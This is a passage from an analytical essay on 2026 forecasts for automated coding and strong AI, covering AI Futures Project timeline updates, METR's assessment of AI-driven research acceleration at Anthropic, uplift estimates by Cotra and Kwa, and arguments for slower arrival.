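Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported earlier median dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had published its new task suite and results for new models, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

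Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months, from the forecast. He based this change on his own judgement, whereas measurements supported the change in doubling time.

Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026. Reaching even the lower requirement, a year of work (2,000 hours), would take 10.7 more doublings, which at a steady four months each would end in September 2029. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 forecast therefore already assumed that progress would accelerate.

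By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had decided that time horizons were a poor basis for forecasting the date. Nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree sharply about how fast their growth will accelerate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods.

One method extrapolates revenue. In December, the forecasters calculated that if the leading AI companies' sales of about $20 billion kept growing 4.1-fold a year, they would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. They admitted there was something silly about this. In August, they instead linked the leading company's revenue to its models' abilities, then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue could still rise for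 reasons other than better models, such as a company shifting computing power from research to serving customers.

The other new method, which the authors prefer, extrapolates uplift, or how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. But the agreement only weakly supports the dates, because the same person chose all the inputs, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured answers they already believed.

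### Why three authors give three dates

These were the authors' forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier updates had left this unclear, and some authors' assumptions differed from what their documents implied. The AI Futures Project revised its dates again on 10 November.

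The three authors' 10% dates for an Automated Coder are within five months of each other, while their 90% dates are forty years apart. They agree that it could arrive very soon, and disagree mainly about how long it might take if it doesn't.

Much of this difference comes from how far each author trusts the model. Kokotajlo mostly accepts its results. In December he had been unimpressed by arguments that AI was about to hit some limit, though he took two possible limits seriously, AI's ability to learn on the job and to learn from little data.

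Lifland recalls that the first model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while he intuitively expected 2030. He now thinks his intuition was closer, so he still adds time to allow for unknown mistakes, though less than before because the new model has been tested more thoroughly. He also thinks a shortage of good training data could slow progress.

Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. He worries that AI's technical skill could improve faster than its judgement and trustworthiness. Engineers would then have to keep checking its work, and uplift would grow more slowly. But he also expects companies to spend more on AI than the model assumes.

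The disagreement doesn't seem to be shrinking. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were about two years apart at the start of 2026 and still were in August. In the comments under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader asked which milestones would settle the disagreement. Lifland didn't name any and agreed that the situation was "somewhat concerning".

That reader also noted that Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was less than two and a half years away, or before February 2029. Even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the three forecasters, thus put about a year between automating code and strong AI.

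### A forecast from three numbers

The uplift method has a simple version that anyone can check. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model extrapolates the excess over 1. With present uplift *u*, a doubling time of *d* months for the excess, and an uplift of *A* when the Automated Coder arrives:

months until arrival = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>((*A* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at arrival, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(19), or about 4.2 doublings. Counting from mid-August 2026, uplift would be 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty, and would reach 20 after about 21 months, in May 2028. The table changes one of the three medians at a time, counting from the same date.

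| What changes | Months | Arrival |
|---|---:|---|
| Nothing (2 now, five months, 20 needed) | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 4 now | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is 1.2 now | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 1.04 now | 44 | April 2030 |
| The excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| The excess doubles every ten months | 42 | March 2030 |
| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

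The arrival date depends less on the starting uplift than on the doubling time. If uplift is really 1.2, AI helps only a fifth as much as Kokotajlo thinks, but arrival is just a year later. Doubling the doubling time doubles the whole wait. The last row uses the full model's median of 32, which its developers think is a little too high.

Kokotajlo's actual median is half a year earlier than this version gives, partly because the doubling time in the full model shortens as AI gets closer to being able to do all the coding.

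### How much faster do programmers work with AI?

The best experimental evidence on uplift comes from METR, though its studies were not done at AI companies. In its first study, from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reported on a second study, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

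This time AI seemed to help. Developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect. The savings correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 (1 ÷ 0.82) and 1.04.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. Such tasks would have shown a large uplift. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

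In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's own staff reported far more uplift, with a geometric mean of 4 when using Mythos Preview. Some of the difference could be real, because Anthropic's engineers have better models than METR's developers did and may be better at using them. But METR's first study found that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite wrong, and people who build an AI system have reasons to think well of it.

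Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement between these extremes. He also relied on a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI makes AI research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive, and coding alone should gain more. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast an uplift of around 2 in research engineering by early 2027, so Kokotajlo thinks AI reached that level a few months early.

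The evidence for the doubling time is even weaker. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually good for its release date, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who both suspect slower growth.

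The authors argue that exaggeration by staff doesn't matter much unless it got worse over time. But the two surveys aren't really comparable, because the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean, which a few very high answers can raise. A small error in the first figure also matters a lot, because it was so close to 1. If the true uplift in September was 1.5, the excess over 1 grew only sixfold, and the uncorrected doubling time rises from 2 months to 2.7.

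In April, one of the authors had written in a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that a solid trend in uplift would be "significantly better than the METR trend". That's right, because uplift is much closer to what the Automated Coder is supposed to deliver. But a trend drawn from two staff surveys isn't solid. The METR trend they gave up was better measured, which is a good reason to use both.

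### Marking AI 2027 against events

The scenario gives many figures that can be compared with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to its predicted pace. They found that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

Results varied widely by measure. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario's prediction was 85%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph the authors had publicised. In the scenario, OpenBrain trained a model with 4 × 10<sup>27</sup>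 FLOP, but Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no real company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

They raised the overall figure to about 75% in July 2026 and to 70–90% in August. More recent data had looked better, but they had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Since SWE-bench was one of the scenario's worst misses, part of the improvement probably comes from no longer counting it.

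Lifland and Kokotajlo also forecast by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in AI 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain has an automated coder by January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would take 28 months and arrive around August 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months and arrive around March 2028.

Uplift, the measure closest to what AI 2027 forecasts, was among the furthest behind the scenario, mainly because the authors now think they overestimated how much AI was helping programmers at the start of 2025. An average that includes revenue and data centres can look healthy and hide this lag. The average also includes public awareness of AI, the authors' biggest miss, which one of them thought they perhaps should have left out because AI doesn't improve any faster when people notice it.

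The authors think the scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong because China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the scenario.

None of this tests the most important part of the scenario, the leap from AIs that program well to superintelligence. That leap takes place entirely in 2027 and depends on AI making AI research several times faster. For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mainly extends existing trends in computing, algorithms and test scores, so accurate forecasts for those years wouldn't show that the leap will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues warned that their forecast was much less certain after 2026.

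## The measured speed-up of AI research at Anthropic

Until late 2026, the public evidence that AI was speeding up its own development came mostly from staff surveys and counts of code. On 5 November, METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Within a week, *AI 2027* moved its forecasts earlier again.

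### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. Two things slow this loop. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. They also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time however quickly an AI writes the code.

Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes *h* times as much research as the one before, and each doubling makes research go *s* times faster. Then:

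time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *h* ÷ *s*

The loop accelerates if *s* is greater than *h* and fades if *s* is smaller. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and *h* is 1.5. If each doubling makes research twice as fast, the next two take 9 months and 6.75 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 48 months, though in practice something would run out first. If each doubling makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next two take 15 months and almost 19 months. AI still helps, but progress slows unless the company keeps adding people and chips.

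The need for experiments makes *s* smaller than it looks. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the speed of research is roughly labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>, where compute is what researchers use for experiments. If an AI doubles the labour and the number of chips stays the same, research becomes only 1.46 times as fast, slightly below an *h* of 1.5. Adding 10% more chips with each doubling would bring the speed-up above 1.5.

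*Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) gives an example of a small feedback loop at Anthropic. The company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September, mostly because of Claude, and its system for storing and merging code couldn't handle the volume. Claude then helped a team of seven build a new system. This only relieved a bottleneck that Claude had caused, which is a much smaller achievement than building a better Claude.

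Another of Zinner's examples is closer to the real loop of AI improving AI. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how much room for improvement the original code left, so real training runs probably won't speed up nearly as much.

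### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The staff saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

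The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the result also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

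When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. He points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that pattern. METR is more cautious and says the unreleased models make a lasting change of pace "look more plausible" than a one-time jump.

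Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They also drew on the interviews and internal data in reaching this judgement.

METR is less sure what caused the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered a lot when it began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

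The interviews suggest how AI might be helping. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that Mythos Preview had almost eliminated this delay. Another gave an internal agent system ten ideas at once to "see what sticks". But a third thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI. Researchers saw "signs of life", but AI couldn't yet make very important contributions to the main parts of model training entirely by itself.

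METR saw no clear sign in the index that progress was still accelerating, as it would be if the loop had taken off. METR said other evidence made continued acceleration more plausible, but Anthropic had redacted that evidence.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to list what had been removed, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

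Readers can debate the index because METR published the chart, but they can't assess the 80% figure in the same way because METR's reasons for it are mostly redacted. They also can't check METR's finding that there was no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers one of the most important results. Even the full version might not settle these questions, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

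In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with all this, but would have given readers a rather different impression.

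The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". A model reaches it if Anthropic sees or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic said in the filing for its sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

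There are also some reasons to question METR's independence. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future by criticising redactions, but it criticised them anyway, which is somewhat reassuring.

### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling implies a much larger effect on researchers, though the figure may sound small when programmers already say AI makes them several times faster. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted material. Her calculation has three steps.

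The first separates better algorithms from more training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, and METR found that training compute hadn't started growing faster, so algorithms must account for all the extra progress. If algorithms normally supply half of total progress, they and compute each contribute half a unit in a normal year. To double the total to two units while compute still contributes half a unit, algorithms must contribute one and a half, three times their normal amount. If they normally supply two thirds, they need to contribute only 2.5 times their normal amount. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

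In the second step, Cotra separates labour from experiments, assuming that they matter about equally and that compute for experiments has not sped up. Algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, hiring and more chips were enough to make up for this, but the number of people still grows at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, the necessary uplift to labour is about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

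When she says tenfold, she means it's as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes outside. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way.

Small changes to the first number greatly affect the last. The table shows the first two steps, assuming that algorithms normally account for half of progress and that AI causes all the acceleration.

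| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

So METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 3 to 25 for labour. The weight given to experiments matters less. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour instead of 0.5, the 9 in the third row becomes 7.4.

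Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is surprisingly close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. The staff figure only weakly supports hers, because it comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a more formal Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

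Zinner says that a much better tool would be enough to produce a steadier, faster pace, so the pace alone can't show whether there's a feedback loop. But if Cotra's third step is right about ideas, a tool that stopped improving would produce only a temporary speed-up. A lasting faster pace would then need AI that keeps getting more useful to researchers, which is at least the first half of the loop.

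### An estimate from code

In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa started instead from how much code Anthropic's people produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. The figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which warns that it almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI hadn't helped with the other half. In the simplest model:

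researcher uplift = (increase in code)<sup>share of time spent coding</sup> = 8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

The estimated uplift depends surprisingly little on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and discussion. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have spent less time coding once it got faster, and they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made them at least 23 times faster at it. That would free up a lot of time for other work, giving an uplift of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they would now spend nearly all their time coding, and a speed-up of about four would explain the eightfold output, giving an uplift of 3.07.

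Kwa worries more that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was large. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the estimated uplift to around 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing a diagram of all the tasks in a project. But if AI makes the other half of the job even 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate rises to 3.2. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and says that others at METR disagree.

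The estimates of 2.5 and 10 can both be right, because they refer to different times and Kwa counted only help with code. If Cotra's first two steps are applied in reverse, an uplift of 2.5 means that algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and AI overall about 1.3 times as fast, which is believable for the spring of 2026. To reach 10 in October, uplift would have had to quadruple in about five months, while Anthropic's staff reported that it tripled, from 4 in March to 12. A forum commenter, dprkay (2026), suggests a similar pattern in *dprkay's Shortform*, based on the shape of METR's chart, with progress about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and twice as fast only recently.

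If so, the acceleration is quite new and still growing, as we'd expect from the loop. But it's also possible that Kwa's estimate was and still is about right, and that Cotra's is far too high because something other than AI explains part of the doubling.

Not long before, Greenblatt would have found even Kwa's figure fairly high. In April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called a true fourfold uplift, one as useful as letting every employee work four hours for each hour that passes, very unlikely. He wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it had happened. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

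### The forecast moves back to 2027

The AI Futures Project published its revision five days after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's doubling and 80% figures that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2<sup>0.8</sup>). By that estimate, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario they had described for much of the year as too fast.

All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which corresponds to strong AI, at 35–65% before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The authors said they had published quickly because of the urgency and might have made errors in the modelling.

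They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
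| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out the feedback loop. The straight-line extension of research taste assumes that progress won't accelerate beyond its current pace, and it still gives 2027. That makes the forecast more robust than the one in *AI 2027*, which relied on a curve that rises to infinity. Davidson's model does need the loop, and it assumes that better software can keep progress accelerating without extra chips.

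The last method is the least convincing. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs, under 4% of the model's runs reached 1.7 by November, and filtering discards the rest. The remaining runs are mostly ones in which AI was already unusually good at research, so they give early dates. If the model gave 1.7 such a low probability because it leaves something out, these runs match the measurement for the wrong reason. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

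The agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, as it was in August, because almost all of them use either METR's assessment or data from Anthropic. An error in the 1.9 would affect several rows of the table at once. The staff reports are especially fragile. In Kokotajlo's simple uplift formula from August, replacing his starting value of 2 with October's figure of 12 would bring the Automated Coder forward to February 2027. Either that milestone is now very close, or people's sense of their own speed shouldn't be used in a formula.

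Other people have also changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

### What else could explain it

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but later changed his mind about what they showed. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies also use chips for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to give them more chips to match. Counting those chips separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

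This concerns the weakest assumption in Cotra's calculation, that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Under that assumption, tripling algorithmic progress took nine times the labour. If Anthropic had also tripled experiment compute, three times the labour would have been enough, because the square root of 3 × 3 is 3. In Greenblatt's version, labour would then get 55% of the credit. If this split applies to the 80% that METR assigned to AI, AI's share is about 44%.

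Tadepalli's argument rests on what Anthropic had reason to do, not on a measurement of how many chips the researchers got. Somebody could also reply that AI deserves credit for the extra chips, since it made them worth using. The source of the speed-up still matters a lot for a forecast. A company can copy a better AI for almost nothing, but if each step of the loop also takes three times as many chips, the supply of chips limits how fast the loop can go. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Experiments per researcher hit a record in August, and OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly.

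nostalgebraist, who had also criticised Cotra's older forecast, offers an explanation that doesn't need AI researchers at all. In a November 2026 comment on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), he points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but had a very similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did.

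This simple explanation fits the public data well. It also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and the fact that the estimate shrinks to 1.4 when every developer's models are included. However, Anthropic had released a reasoning model by early 2025, so the large-scale version must have come well after the first one. The explanation also doesn't account for why METR, having seen the internal data, still thought AI caused most of the *current* acceleration, but nostalgebraist can't be expected to answer that because the evidence is redacted.

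A late catch-up should give one change of pace and then a straight line, while a strong enough feedback loop should make the line bend upwards again. The available data points don't yet show which account is right. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at about 1.6 times the old pace also fits quite well. He adds that the error bars are large enough that some of the pattern could be noise.

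METR measured progress on tasks with clear instructions, so even if AI caused the whole acceleration, the result may not apply to real research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how AI performs in such work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI finds internally and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 4.3 months each it would delay a forecast by less than two years. Early forecasts are harder to reconcile with the growth of OpenAI's internal horizon, which was much slower from June to October than they predict. The gap was therefore widening during the months when METR thought AI research was speeding up.

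Tadepalli argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, so it supports an early Superhuman AI Researcher much better than an early Top-Expert-Dominating AI. People with long timelines often accept that AI may soon be very good at AI research. They doubt that it would then quickly master everything else, because that may require data from other fields that AI research can't supply. They had no reason to change that view on 5 November.

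## The case that arrival will be slower

Many people who have followed the events of 2026 still expect strong AI to take much longer than a year or two. Some think institutions will take decades to absorb AI. Others think today's methods lack an important ability, or that chips, power or people to check the work will run short. Companies and governments may also choose to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic have already done for a few weeks.

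### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University gave the best-known version of the institutional argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their other examples of normal technologies are electricity and the internet, so the term allows for large effects. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making products from them, and people deciding to use those products. In Narayanan's slides, a language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is a product, and early adoption is when individuals start making simple apps with it. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades.

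In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. Making discovery instant would save only about five more months.

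This argument is about AI's effects, and it's compatible with strong AI arriving soon. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also made claims about capability, rejecting a "fast takeoff" and calling superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. But they described a future with AI far more advanced than the systems of the time, and they didn't claim that progress would stop there. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected capabilities "to continue improving quickly". They now attribute the delay to how slowly people and organisations change.

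Someone could accept all of that and still give HLMI a 50% chance by 2030, because HLMI depends only on what is feasible. The argument matters more for LEAP's AGI, which must be on sale and whose date depends on when a panel agrees it exists.

The essay *AI is not normal technology* grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the later effects will be fast. A better reply is that AI companies are the first to use their own systems. Anthropic can let Claude write training code without anything like a clinical trial, so institutions do least to slow AI research itself, which is where the feedback loop would start. Outside the companies, events in 2026 have given more support to the argument that institutions slow AI's effects. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but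 California could still take them off the freeways in a day.

Slow adoption could also delay strong AI itself, if some abilities require data that only real use can supply. For example, a model may not be able to learn to run a hospital ward until a hospital starts using it for that work.

### What present methods may lack

The strongest survey evidence that current AI is missing an ability comes from a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people surveyed, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% also saw a major role for symbolic AI, an older style of AI based on explicit rules and logic,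 in any system that approaches human reasoning.

It is easy to read too much into the 76%, because respondents were judging whether a method would work, not when AGI would arrive. Someone who thinks AGI needs one new idea may expect that idea next year. The phrase "current approaches" is also dated. When AAAI published the report in March 2025, models that reason at length before answering were about six months old. If those models, or the teams of agents that followed, count as a new approach, AGI could arrive in 2028 without proving the 76% wrong.

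The mathematics of 2026 partly supports the respondents who favoured symbolic AI. Lean, which checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is entirely symbolic, but a neural network did most of the work of finding the proof.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the most prominent critic of language models as a path to human-level AI. In talks in 2023, he argued that their mistakes pile up. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, then:

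chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *e* at one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 attempts. By this reasoning, a model should have had almost no chance of producing 17 million lines of correct proof. The formula is wrong because it assumes that mistakes are permanent. Models can detect and correct their errors, and a proof checker will reject a bad step.

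LeCun's other main argument has held up better. He thinks text teaches a system too little about how the physical world behaves, and robots are still well behind in 2026. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI to learn about the physical world more directly. His argument may not matter much, though, if strong AI is defined to cover only desk work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best case that AI's difficulty learning on the job will slow its arrival. In a June 2025 essay, he compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each attempt, you write down what went wrong, and the next student reads your notes and tries to play without any practice. No set of notes would be good enough. People are useful at work largely because they build up context and learn from small failures, and Patel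 thought there was about an even chance that AI would learn this way by 2032.

Memory tests from 2026 suggest that the weakness remains. Patel, one of the best advocates of the missing-ability argument, has nonetheless lost some confidence in it. He has moved his dates earlier and, as Mowshowitz reported, now expects superintelligence by 2030. He may think that the problem is closer to a solution, or that AI can get very far without one.

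If strong AI does need a new idea, that mostly lengthens the tail of a forecast. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding the idea. Counting from December 2026, they have a 50% chance of finding it by mid-2033 and a 90% chance by late 2048. If AI doubles the speed of research, those dates become spring 2030 and late 2037. The argument for a missing idea and the argument for a feedback loop are therefore compatible. A forecaster who believes both should expect an earlier date than one who believes only the first, while still allowing for a long wait.

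### Can AI do research that nobody can mark automatically?

The missing ability could also be competence in open-ended work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an AI agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credits for experiments, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

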